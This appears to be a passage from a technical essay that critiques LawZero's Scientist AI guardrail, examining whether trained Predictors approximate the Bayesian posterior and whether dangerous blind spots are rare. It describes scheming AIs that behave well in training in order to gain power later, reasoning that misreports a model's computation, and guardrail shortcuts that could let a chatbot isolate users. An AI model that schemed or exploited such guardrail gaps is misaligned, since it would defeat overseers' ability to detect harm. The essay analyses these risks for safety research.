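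A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In the second experiment by Shai and colleagues, no single layer contained a good linear representation of the belief states. They found one only when they combined the activations of all the layers. The hand-built network solved the same task, so it must have tracked the relevant information, but a linear probe would have missed it.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) reports an experiment in which changing part of the input revealed that a network's answers did not depend on information it needed. The network had to recognize a numerical pattern in a sequence of symbols whose meanings changed every time. A header at the start gave the current meanings. The network failed at the task, and its error stayed at 1.55 bits whether the header was correct, wrong or missing.

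Removing a component, such as an attention head, can show that a network's answers depend on it, but not that it ranks hypotheses. A stronger test, which none of these experiments ran, would raise the weight that a network appears to give one hypothesis and leave its other activations unchanged, then check whether its answers change as Bayes' rule predicts. If raising the weight also led the network to examine different hypotheses, that weight would be a good candidate for an internal criterion.

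### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, study how a trained network adapts to a new task instead of using probes, partly because probe results are ambiguous. If the network's predictions are based on a particular law, it should need only a few examples to learn other quantities that follow from that law.

One experiment trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The training used log loss, and the transformer learned to predict which small bin of space each planet would occupy next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

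They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network received the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

A larger version of the experiment used 10,000 solar systems and a search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

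One objection is that a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so a network given only positions has little chance of working out the force. Vafa and colleagues partly address this by including two force readings from each test system in the additional training. Because the masses in a system don't change, the network then only had to learn how the force varies with distance.

Predicting these orbits did not require Newton's law. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse, and Kepler's geometric rules would predict its position just as well. A network that used those rules could reach the same minimum loss as one that calculated forces. The result is therefore good evidence that excellent predictions needn't come from the law that generated the data. It is weaker evidence about what the original network computed, because the additional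 training changed the network and nobody examined its activations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the result as a failure of gravitational forces to emerge in the network's internal representations, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. It also says the reason for the failure remains unclear.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. The networks were then trained further to reconstruct the board, and they often misplaced pieces in ways that left the set of legal next moves correct. On new tasks, they also tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves.

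This is compatible with the finding that a transformer represents belief states differently even when they give the same next-bit probabilities, because a network may contain a distinction without using it when it adapts to a new task. The two results are also evidence about different things, since a linear probe tests what one can read from the activations, while additional training tests which patterns the network learns most easily.

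### The same image from two networks

In the image-classifier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, networks with similar losses differed in their outputs as well as their embeddings. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs are practically identical. Each network receives the coordinates of one pixel and returns its color. Running it on every pixel produces a picture of a skull, so the picture shows everything the network does on the pixel grid.

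The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form. They then gave a second network the same layers, started it with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull.

One can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate pictures are irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the bred network opens the mouth or makes the skull wink, while changing a weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense.

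Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with two other pictures and with a more common type of neuron, and they checked that it was not an artifact of the coordinate system used to view the activations. The task was to copy colors, so there was no posterior and no log loss, and one of the networks did not come from gradient descent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much two networks trained on the same loss will differ. But in this case two networks computed practically the same function with very different internal organizations, and the difference came from the search process that produced each one. Nothing suggests that the trained network, though disorganized, has an aim.

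### Comparing an internal ranking with the posterior

The most useful experiment for the argument about hidden aims would identify an internal criterion in a trained network and compare it with the exact posterior. No published study seems to do this. Piotrowski and colleagues come close, because they recovered an intermediate quantity from a network and knew the exact posterior it should lead to. But their network had to track only three hidden states and never had to leave one out.

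In the closest study from 2026, Dalal and colleagues used codes on 16 symbols. Half of the codes shift every symbol by the same amount, and the other half are drawn from the full set of one-to-one codes. One example doesn't distinguish the two kinds. If a second example fits the same shift, the posterior probability of "shift" rises to 0.94, and a third match raises it to 0.995. A transformer with 2.8 million weights tracked this posterior with an average error of 0.04. With another special kind of code, which restores the original symbol when applied twice, the average error was 0.004.

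These figures measure a ranking of hypotheses inferred from the network's outputs. If the network gives the shifted symbol a probability of about 0.94 after two examples, one can calculate the weight it should be giving "shift". Any network with the same outputs would get the same score, including one with no internal number for either hypothesis. Dalal and colleagues leave probing for such numbers to future work.

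They also report a small test relevant to LawZero's plan to use explanations to reveal what a system has learned. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, examples of the codes that undo themselves. When the pattern determined the answer and the evidence for it was strong, GPT-4o put 98.7% of its next-token probability on the correct symbol. When they asked it to reason step by step, its written reasoning did not mention the pattern, and only 9% of its final answers were correct, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The test used one prompt format and few samples. Scientist AI would also train its explanations differently, so the result is more a warning about written reasoning in general than a prediction about LawZero's design.

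All the successful networks had an easier task than Scientist AI would have. They could track three or five hidden states at once, or replace trillions of codes with a short list of the symbols used. Shai and colleagues note that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer's activations have, so a network could only store a compressed version. What such a network would keep or discard is unknown, and an internal criterion could have the most influence on choices of this kind.

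## What a network that stops short of the optimum can get wrong

Every real Predictor will have some excess loss, and the size of that excess limits how often and how far its answers can differ from the posterior.

### What a small excess allows

Suppose the posterior probability that an action causes harm is 0.5, and the network answers 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, the excess loss on this question is

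0.5 log (0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log (0.5/0.99) = 1.61.

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. If the network's average excess loss over all training questions is 0.001 nats, it can make an error this large, with an excess of 1.61 nats, on at most 0.001/1.61 of them, or about 1 in 1,600. Any larger share would push the average above 0.001, because the excess on the other questions is never negative.

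If LawZero's guaranteed share of the training weight for harm questions is 10%, and in the worst case all the excess falls on them, their average excess is 0.01 nats, and the network can answer 0.01 instead of 0.5 on at most 0.62% of them. But smaller errors cost far less:

| Posterior | Network's answer | Excess loss (nats) | Largest possible share of all questions | Largest possible share of harm questions |
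|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.062% | 0.62% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 2.4% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 7.1% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 71% | 100% |

These are worst cases, and a real network may do much better. But a guardrail against catastrophes deals mostly with small probabilities, where the loss constrains the answers least. The network could report a 1% risk as 0.1% on most of the harm questions and still keep its average excess loss within 0.001.

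The 10% guarantee also covers harm questions only as a group. If questions about attacks on water supplies carry 0.01% of the total weight, their average excess could be as high as 10 nats. The network could then answer 0.01 instead of 0.5 on every one of them.

The choice of loss also matters, because losses with the same optimum can penalize the same errors differently. Reporting 0.1% for a 1% risk adds about 1/115 as much expected loss as reporting 1% for a 50% risk under the logarithmic score, but only about 1/3,000 as much under the Brier score. LawZero has not chosen its loss, so nobody can yet say which errors a given excess loss would allow in Scientist AI.

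### Where a limited network puts its errors

The best network of limited size can concentrate its error on a few answers instead of making a small error on every one. In the coin example, a network with only four internal states has to give the same answer for at least two different numbers of heads. Merging zero heads with one head adds 0.0013 nats to the average loss, and any other merger adds at least 0.0078. The best four-state network therefore gives exact answers for two, three and four heads, and answers 0.14 for both zero and one. The true posteriors for zero and one are 0.06 and 0.16, so the larger error falls on zero heads, the rarest case.

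Suppose the developers now give the trials with zero heads ten times as much weight. The best answer for the merged state drops to 0.09, which is closer to the posterior for zero heads but further from the posterior for one head. In a network of fixed size, extra weight on harm questions would likewise reduce accuracy on other questions, and some of those may concern facts that the harm estimates depend on.

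A network can also save capacity by using a *proxy*, a quantity that takes less computation than the posterior and usually leads to the same answer. For example, it might estimate whether a chemical procedure is dangerous by checking for known dangerous ingredients instead of working out the reactions. Suppose this works on all but one question in 2,000, where ordinary ingredients combine dangerously and the network answers 0.01 instead of 0.5. The proxy then adds about 0.0008 nats to the average loss. If the capacity needed to work out the reactions could reduce the average loss by 0.002 nats when used elsewhere, the network with the lowest achievable loss will use the proxy, and more training at the same size won't remove it.

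The proxy is an internal criterion that differs from the posterior. It arises from minimizing the loss, without any hidden aim. But it fails on the same kind of question every time, so a person or an AI system that discovered which kind could exploit the failure.

### Theories that are cheap to use

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a similar preference in their own design. The system weighs a theory partly by how probable the theory makes the data, and they suggested using the network itself to estimate this likelihood. A detailed theory often gives high probability to only a few possible observations. Working out which ones may take more computation than the network can do, so the network will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits. The theory then loses weight to rivals that are less accurate but easier to use.

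Their example is quantum physics. Its equations take too much computation to solve for large molecules, so the system would rely on chemistry for those, and on biology for larger systems still. Human scientists do the same, and the shortcuts work well within their domains. But the exact posterior does not depend on how hard a theory is to use.

Suppose two theories have equal priors, and the detailed one makes the data eight times as probable as the simple one, so its posterior probability is 0.89. If the network can recover only a twentieth of the detailed theory's likelihood, it will give that theory a probability of 0.29 instead. Suppose also that a procedure has a 50% chance of causing an explosion under the detailed theory, but only a 1% chance under the simple theory, which leaves out the relevant reaction. The network's estimate of the risk would then be 0.15 instead of 0.45. So on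 the proponents' account, the trained system would rank theories partly by how much computation they require.

### Networks that learn a different posterior

Some trained networks give answers close to an exact posterior, but not the one that minimizes their loss. The evidence comes from *in-context learning*, in which a network works out a new task from examples in its input, with its weights fixed.

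Suppose a network is trained to predict flips of coins drawn from a fixed collection, where each coin has either a 0.50 or a 0.75 chance of heads. After four heads in a row, the training optimum is a *memorizing* predictor that gives a fifth head probability 0.71. A *generalizing* predictor, which treats every possible chance of heads as equally likely, gives it probability 0.83. The memorizing predictor does better on coins from the collection, while the generalizing predictor does better on average when the coins can have any bias.

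Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how inputs related to outputs, with some noise added. A transformer saw up to 16 examples from one task and predicted the outputs. They trained it to minimize squared error on a fixed collection of tasks and varied the size of the collection.

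With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorizing predictor, which is the training optimum. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, the generalizing predictor here. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, training on more examples per task brought the transformer closer to the training optimum. Above that threshold, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss.

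Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the transformer had learned a blurred version of the optimum. They replaced each task in the memorizing predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this predictor on new tasks, so it was doing something other than storing the tasks imprecisely.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such results as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has a lower training loss, but it has to store every task. They measured complexity by compressing the program and data that each predictor needs, and described a transformer's answers as a weighted average of the two predictors' answers. The log-odds of the weight on memorizing are

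γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. The numbers α and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformers' answers, as does a third number that determines how strongly complexity counts. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the simpler predictor gets most of the weight. The loss term grows with training and can eventually overtake it.

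The formula predicted transformers' answers closely in three kinds of task, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression. Wider networks behaved as if they penalized complexity less, and they memorized more. Wurgaft and colleagues did not look inside the networks, so the formula's weights describe the answers and may not correspond to any internal quantity.

They also dispute part of the earlier result. When they trained transformers to predict the colors of balls drawn from urns, even those trained on many different urns slowly drifted towards memorizing. On this view, a network above the supposed threshold would also approach the training optimum if trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues, however, had trained a small transformer four times as long without seeing their threshold move. Both groups ran finite experiments on different tasks, so the long-run behavior remains uncertain.

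The formula also suggests that small improvements in loss take disproportionately long to learn. The two predictors have equal weight when

N = (C / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, halving the loss advantage would quadruple the training needed. If the same trade-off applies to proxies, a network might keep one for a very long time when the correction is complicated and saves only 0.0008 nats. In the regression experiments, the simpler predictor also did better on new tasks, but a simple check for dangerous ingredients has no such advantage.

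### Explanations that training never finds

GFlowNets, which learn to sample hypotheses from the posterior, can miss a good one altogether. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this with a chain of hypotheses. The network starts at one end and at each step either stops or moves on. The hypotheses at both ends have high reward, and those in between have low reward. When the network trains on its own samples, it fails to learn the right distribution within a reasonable time.

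If the network is at first equally likely to stop or continue at each step, it reaches the end of a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts. Meanwhile, it learns to stop at the near end. Suppose the two ends have equal reward, so each should get almost half the probability. A network that nearly always stops at the near end, and has learned a total reward half the true one, will have almost no loss on the trajectories it usually samples. It is therefore hard to tell from the training loss that half the posterior is missing.

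Random steps help the network explore but may not be enough. In an example from *Avoid What You Know* (2026), a GFlowNet that sometimes takes random steps oversamples a region it already fits well and misrepresents other regions of high probability.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that Scientist AI should consider every existing human theory as a candidate. It would then not overlook any theory already proposed, although they accept that it could still miss better ones. Missing even one theory can make a guardrail underestimate risk. Suppose the missing theory should have 40% of the weight and gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, while the other theories give it a 1% chance. The risk is then about 21%, but the system reports 1%.

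Other errors persist however well the network explores. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied GFlowNets that build graphs one link at a time. They used a common kind of network that cannot distinguish certain pairs of links and so must give both links in a pair the same probability. In one example, the two links lead to graphs with rewards of 4 and 8, so the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but the network can only give 1/2 to each. When they trained such networks on rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the error never changed. A modified network that also received information about the resulting graphs learned the correct probabilities.

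da Silva and colleagues also proved that the damage from a local error depends on how much probability flows through that point. Suppose a network makes ten yes-or-no choices, and all 1,024 results should be equally likely. If it makes the first choice 60–40 instead of 50–50, it moves 10 percentage points of probability from one half of the results to the other. The same error at one of the 512 possible final choices moves only 0.02 percentage points.

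### More computing power

Bengio and colleagues mainly reply that such errors shrink as computing power grows. In their 2025 design, the network trains on synthetic examples generated from the system's own theories. Developers can generate as many as their computing budget allows, so a shortage of real data doesn't limit how closely the network can approximate the posterior. By contrast, they say, language models have become more prone to deception with more computing power.

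Some experiments support this. The networks that Müller and colleagues trained improved with more simulated datasets, and wider transformers came closer to the memorizing optimum. In the coin example, adding a fifth internal state eliminates the error.

But the benefit of more computing power depends on how it is used. The graph-building network needed different inputs, and more training without them would have achieved nothing. A GFlowNet that keeps sampling the near end of a chain can use a great deal of computing power before it finds the far end. The reply also gives no rate of improvement, so developers cannot use it to tell how far a particular Predictor is from the posterior.

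### Margins of error

Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose a safety margin to allow for the remaining error. Under their Claim 4.18, if the Predictor's answers are within δ of the posterior on nearly all relevant questions, one can shrink the acceptable range by δ at each end. Suppose a guardrail should allow an action only if the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05, and δ is 0.02. The guardrail then requires an answer below 0.03. Every action that passes has a posterior probability of harm below 0.05, except possibly on the few questions where the error exceeds δ.

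The logic is sound, but it requires developers to know δ, which a small average excess loss doesn't establish. Answering 0.03 when the posterior is 0.05 adds only 0.0057 nats to the expected loss. With an average excess of 0.001 and 10% of the weight on harm questions, the network could make this error on every harm question. Guaranteeing that it does so on at most 1% of them would require an average excess about 170 times smaller.

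Developers usually don't know the excess loss either, because the loss they measure also includes the posterior's entropy. In the coin example, we know that a loss of 0.571 means an excess of 0.001 only because we can calculate the minimum, 0.570. If we couldn't calculate the posterior, we couldn't tell whether 0.571 was already the minimum.

Comparing two networks can reveal an error but can't rule one out. If a larger network scores 0.571 and a smaller one 0.574 on the same questions, the smaller one has an excess of at least 0.003, because the entropy cancels in the subtraction. The larger network's excess remains unknown. If two networks answer 0.1 and 0.3 to the same question, at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more, but two networks that agree may share the same error. For example, graph-building networks with the same blind spot would all answer 1/2.

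Checking that forecasts match outcome frequencies doesn't solve the problem. A network that ignores the flips and always gives a 0.5 probability that the coin is biased is perfectly calibrated, because half of the coins are biased. But its answer differs from the posterior for every number of heads, by up to 0.44.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested using statistical methods to estimate a trained network's errors and put a confidence interval around each answer. They call this uncertainty "computational" because more computation could reduce it even without new data. It is again difficult to find something to compare the answers with. On small problems, developers can calculate the posterior and measure the error directly, but they would have to assume that the error is similar on problems too large for this calculation.

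The 2026 paper also describes a way to use the Predictor to assess its own accuracy. The Predictor can assign a probability to the claim "The posterior probability of harm is below 0.05." Once the prior and data are fixed, this mathematical claim is either true or false, so any uncertainty about it would reflect the Predictor's limited computing power. If the Predictor estimated the probability of harm at 0.03 but gave the claim a probability of only 0.6, the second number would be a useful warning that the first may be wrong. However, both numbers come from the same network, and if it has missed a theory that predicts harm, it may confidently get both wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work.

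### Checks that need only part of the posterior

GFlowNets partly avoid this problem because the minimum of their loss is known to be zero. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the target is at most the quantity that training minimizes. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) also relates the expected loss to errors in the final distribution. But developers can only estimate an expected loss from sampled trajectories, and even a million of them might not reach the far end of the 20-step chain.

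Common substitutes for measuring the error can be misleading. da Silva and colleagues tested two GFlowNet variants that provably learn the wrong distribution when trained without one of the usual constraints. Both variants scored a perfect 100 on the tasks they attempted, according to a popular accuracy measure that compares average rewards. A standard GFlowNet, which learned approximately the right distribution, scored between 81 and 97.

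Their own measure, *flow consistency in sub-graphs*, compares the network's relative probabilities with the relative rewards within small sets of hypotheses. The total reward cancels, so there is no need to compute it. On two test problems, the measure closely tracked the true error (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90) and was up to about 1,000 times faster to compute.

This shows that one can detect errors without the full posterior. Proving that the error is small is harder, because the check covers only the hypotheses it samples. Suppose we add a third hypothesis to the coin example, that somebody staged the sequence heads, heads, tails, tails. With a prior of 0.047, it has a posterior of 0.50 after those flips, which leaves 0.32 for "fair" and 0.18 for "biased". A network that missed the third hypothesis and answered 0.64 for "fair" and 0.36 for "biased" would still have the right ratio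 between them. Only a set of hypotheses that included the staged sequence would reveal the error. The paper's statistical bound on the total error has the same limitation, because one of its terms is the largest gap between the network's and the target's probabilities over all sets of a given size, and computing that gap requires the posterior.

The check also requires the likelihood of the data under each sampled theory, which the network itself estimates in the 2025 design. If it underestimates the likelihood of a theory that takes a lot of computation to use, the rewards will contain the same error as the answers. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.29 on the detailed theory would then pass the check, even though the posterior is 0.89.

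### Abstention

Bengio and colleagues want the system to withhold its answer when the remaining uncertainty is large. For a guardrail, this usually means blocking the action, which is a sensible default when mistakes are serious. But the guardrail can allow an action only if the margin for error is smaller than the harm threshold. If both are 0.05, it blocks everything, because even an estimated probability of zero plus the margin reaches the threshold. Thresholds for catastrophic harm would presumably be much lower, so the error would have to be much smaller for the guardrail to allow anything.

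Abstention works best when the system can detect its uncertainty, but an answer of 0.01 looks the same whether the posterior is 0.01 or 0.5. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *epistemically cautious* if confident errors of this kind become vanishingly rare as training continues. In one version, the Predictor fails on a question if it answers below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. They prove that such failures become rare, but the proof relies on the same convergence assumption as their limit result. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some unusual questions. Whether those errors remain isolated or combine to let a harmful plan through depends on which of the many imperfect Predictors training produces.

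## The claim that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss

Bengio and colleagues accept that training will stop short of the optimum. They argue that very few of the imperfect Predictors at any given level of loss could cause serious harm, and that nothing in training favors those few. They compare a harmful outcome that is hard to bring about to a needle in a haystack. To find the needle reliably, a process needs some signal of how close it is, and training on fixed data provides none. LawZero states the conclusion more bluntly in a public explainer, saying that Scientist AI's training "does not produce a schemer", meaning a system that behaves well during training so it can gain power later.

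### A bound with two factors

The limit result used a(Q), the increase in the log-odds of a chosen harm when the guarded system uses Predictor Q instead of never answering. A Predictor is *dangerous* if a(Q) exceeds the designers' limit A. If A is 0.69, a Predictor that raises a risk from 0.001 to 0.003 is dangerous. Both probabilities come from the posterior, so a Predictor cannot pass as safe by underestimating its own effects. The definition depends only on those effects, so a Predictor with a careless shortcut is as dangerous as one with a hidden aim if both raise the risk equally.

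A *loss band* is the set of Predictors whose training loss falls in the same narrow interval, such as 0.570 to 0.571. Grouping Predictors into bands separates how much training lowers the loss from whether it favors some Predictors over others with nearly the same loss.

Networks with random weights, as at the start of training, can be sorted into bands. *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band of these random networks. *C_bad* is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. For example, if one in a billion random networks in a band is dangerous, and one in a million trained networks in the same band is dangerous, training has multiplied the fraction by 1,000.

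Theorem 5.26 combines the two numbers. For each band B, let r₀(B) be the dangerous fraction among random networks, r_t(B) the dangerous fraction among networks trained for t steps, and w_t(B) the probability that a network's loss is in B after t steps. The chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t is

Σ w_t(B) r_t(B) ≤ C_bad Σ w_t(B) r₀(B) ≤ C_bad R_shell Σ w_t(B) = C_bad R_shell.

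The first inequality uses the definition of C_bad and the second uses the definition of R_shell. The final step holds because the probabilities w_t(B) add up to one.

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The bound holds at every step of training, so it covers networks that never get near the posterior. But once C_bad reaches 1/R_shell, the bound allows any probability up to 1. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebra once the limit on enrichment is assumed, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. A stricter limit A doesn't necessarily help, because it makes more Predictors count as dangerous and so may raise R_shell.

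### Ten thousand errors

To show why R_shell should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 initially healthy users. To cause it, the chatbot would have to wear down each user over, say, 100 critical turns of conversation, and the guardrail would have to wrongly approve every one. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in a band make any particular one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

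0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio has used the same arithmetic for the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good, a player who moves at random has a 10^−200 chance of making 100 good moves in a row.

Both results depend on independence. Bengio and colleagues call their calculation a heuristic and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without that assumption, an error rate of 1% per turn is compatible with very different answers:

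| How the errors are related | Fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All are independent | 10^−20,000 |
| Independent from turn to turn, but the same for every user | 10^−200 |
| One Predictor in a million has a flaw that makes each error 99.9% likely | 4.5 × 10^−11 |
| One Predictor in a million has a flaw that makes every error certain | 10^−6 |
| All occur together or not at all | 10^−2 |

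The chance that all the errors occur is at least the chance of the flaw times the chance that the flaw produces them all. If one Predictor in a million has a flaw that makes every error certain, the chance that all the errors occur together is at least 10^−6, no matter how small the product of the separate error rates is. Such a flaw barely changes the error rate on any single turn, so measuring those rates one at a time would not reveal it.

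An internal criterion could easily be such a flaw. Suppose the Predictor estimates a reply's harm by whether it mentions self-harm, violence or drugs, because this shortcut works for nearly every conversation in its training data. A chatbot could slowly isolate people from their friends without mentioning any of these, and the guardrail would approve all 10,000 turns because of this one mistake. The mistake does damage only if the chatbot behaves this way, but the guardrail is there to catch such behavior.

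Errors on similar questions tend to go together in any network that generalizes, because it uses the same weights to answer them all.

Singling out one Predictor in a million takes about 20 bits of information, while specifying 10,000 independent errors, each with a probability of 1%, takes about 66,000. R_shell therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify a blind spot, and a shortcut may take fewer bits than the accurate computation it replaces.

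Bengio and colleagues recognize that one systematic mistake could be dangerous, and they discuss a case in which the meaning of statements about harm drifts in the same direction across many questions. They reply that Predictors with this drift must be rare within their band, that training doesn't favor them, and that the drift would usually clash with the penalties for inconsistent answers. Those penalties may catch some mistakes of this kind. But a Predictor can consistently overlook social isolation, and the chatbot calculation cannot support the assumption that such a Predictor is rare.

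### The shape of a loss band

Appendix B of the 2026 paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independent errors. It represents a Predictor's errors as a list of numbers, one for each question. In the simplest case, Predictors with the same loss are the same distance from the posterior, so they form the surface of a sphere in a space with one dimension per question.

Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for a particular harm, and that a dangerous Predictor must have at least half of its total squared error on those 10,000. At a random point on the sphere, they account for 1% of the squared error on average. The chance that they account for a share v or more is at most

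exp[−(d/2) D(v ‖ m/d)],

where d is the total number of questions, m is the number that matter for the harm, and D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities v and m/d. For a share of one half, D is 1.61 and the chance is at most about 10^−350,000. Even a share of 2%, twice the average, has a chance of at most about 10^−850. In high dimensions, almost every point is close to the average.

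The general version of the bound adds three corrections:

chance of danger within a band ≤ exp[K + K₀ + log N − dΨ].

Here dΨ, about 807,000 in the example, measures the rarity due to geometry. N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. K₀ measures how much random initialization favors dangerous Predictors, compared with an even spread over the band, and K measures how much training then favors them. Bengio and colleagues expect log N and K to grow with the number of harm-related questions, not the total number of questions. If log N and K were each a few tens of thousands, they would matter little next to 807,000. Initialization could even make dangerous Predictors rarer, because designers can start the network with answers near 0.5, far from the low risk estimates a dangerous Predictor has to give.

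The argument's weak point is its assumption that the band is round. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie along *flat directions*, in which a large error barely raises the loss. The band then stretches in those directions, and most Predictors in it have larger errors there than in other directions. If the loss in the example is 100 times less sensitive to errors on the harm questions, those questions account for 50% of the squared error on average, and a share of about half is typical.

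Such flatness is realistic for the small probabilities a guardrail mostly handles. Under the logarithmic score, a given small error in the log-odds raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the posterior probability. The loss is therefore about 100 times flatter for a question with a posterior of 0.25% than for one with a posterior of 50%. Developers could compensate by giving each harm question 100 times as much weight, if they knew which questions needed it.

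A Predictor with a large share of its error on harm questions is dangerous only if those errors also go in the same direction. If half of the 10,000 risk estimates were too high and half too low, the guardrail would still block many of the harmful turns. Errors in the same direction would again be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but quite likely if they came from one shortcut.

Bengio and colleagues' estimate of the number of dimensions is also doubtful. They take it to be roughly the number of possible questions, which is astronomically large. But small changes to a network with ten billion weights can alter its answers in at most ten billion independent ways, however many questions there are.

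### Which Predictors training favors

The argument for a small C_bad is that the loss does not depend on the consequences of deployment. Training can then favor dangerous Predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss.

One theory of deep learning, the *volume hypothesis*, would make C_bad very small. According to this hypothesis, training tends to find the kinds of low-loss network that take up the most space among all possible weight settings. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a strong version, in which training produces each weight setting with a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(−loss). Within a narrow band of loss, exp(−loss) is nearly constant, so trained networks would be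 distributed like random networks with the same loss, and C_bad would be close to 1. Some evidence for this comes from experiments by Chiang and colleagues, cited by Scherlis and Belrose, in which drawing random networks until one fitted the data gave similar generalization to gradient descent on very simple tasks.

However, Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. They use a bowl-shaped loss to show that gradient descent shrinks errors exponentially faster in steep directions than in flat ones, so the remaining error can become heavily concentrated in the flat directions. Suppose the 10,000 harm-related directions in the earlier example of a million are ten times flatter than the rest. Among random networks with a certain low loss, the harm-related directions contain about 9% of the squared error. When gradient descent from a typical random start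 reaches that same loss, having removed 99.7% of the initial loss, they contain 69%. Nearly every trained network has more than half of its squared error in these directions, which is extremely rare among the random networks.

In this example, gradient descent first corrects the errors that add the most to the loss, and nothing rewards harmful consequences. The example shows that enrichment can be enormous even when the loss ignores consequences. It doesn't show that training produces dangerous Predictors, because the remaining errors would be dangerous only if they went in the same direction.

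Random networks are also a strange baseline for low-loss bands. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. R_shell is well defined even in bands this improbable, but nobody could sample them by drawing random networks.

Bengio and colleagues would not expect a network with random weights to be able to carry out an elaborate harmful plan. That is convincing for ordinary random networks, which contain no information about the world. But Bengio and colleagues recognize that they need the stronger claim that danger remains rare at every level of loss. In a low-loss band, every Predictor can already forecast how people respond to persuasion and how institutions fail. These Predictors therefore all have much of what a complex plan requires, and incompetence no longer makes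 them harmless as it does a typical random network.

The theorem also requires that training not reach any set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. Drawing the initial weights from a bell curve avoids the most obvious violation, because every weight setting then has some probability density. But developers sometimes draw them from a bounded range, and training can move them outside it.

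### Counting arguments about scheming

Other researchers have used counts to argue that dangerous systems are common. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) notes that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or spreading happiness. All these goals can give a system the same reason to behave well in training, so that it survives and gains power later. A system that does well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well.

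According to the *strict* counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy* version, in which scheming deserves substantial probability because there seem to be many ways it could arise and no clear reason why training would avoid them all. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, given a goal-directed system that understands its situation.

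These counts differ from LawZero's mainly in their assumptions. Carlsmith counts the goals available to systems that can already plan, while Bengio and colleagues count patterns of answers. A pattern of 10,000 false answers looks extremely rare if each answer needs its own explanation. But a goal is another possible shared cause, since a planner with a suitable goal could produce them all, and changing that goal might take very few bits. The main reason to think such a planner would still be rare is that the planning machinery takes extra bits to specify, though it takes fewer if accurate prediction already requires a detailed model of how agents plan.

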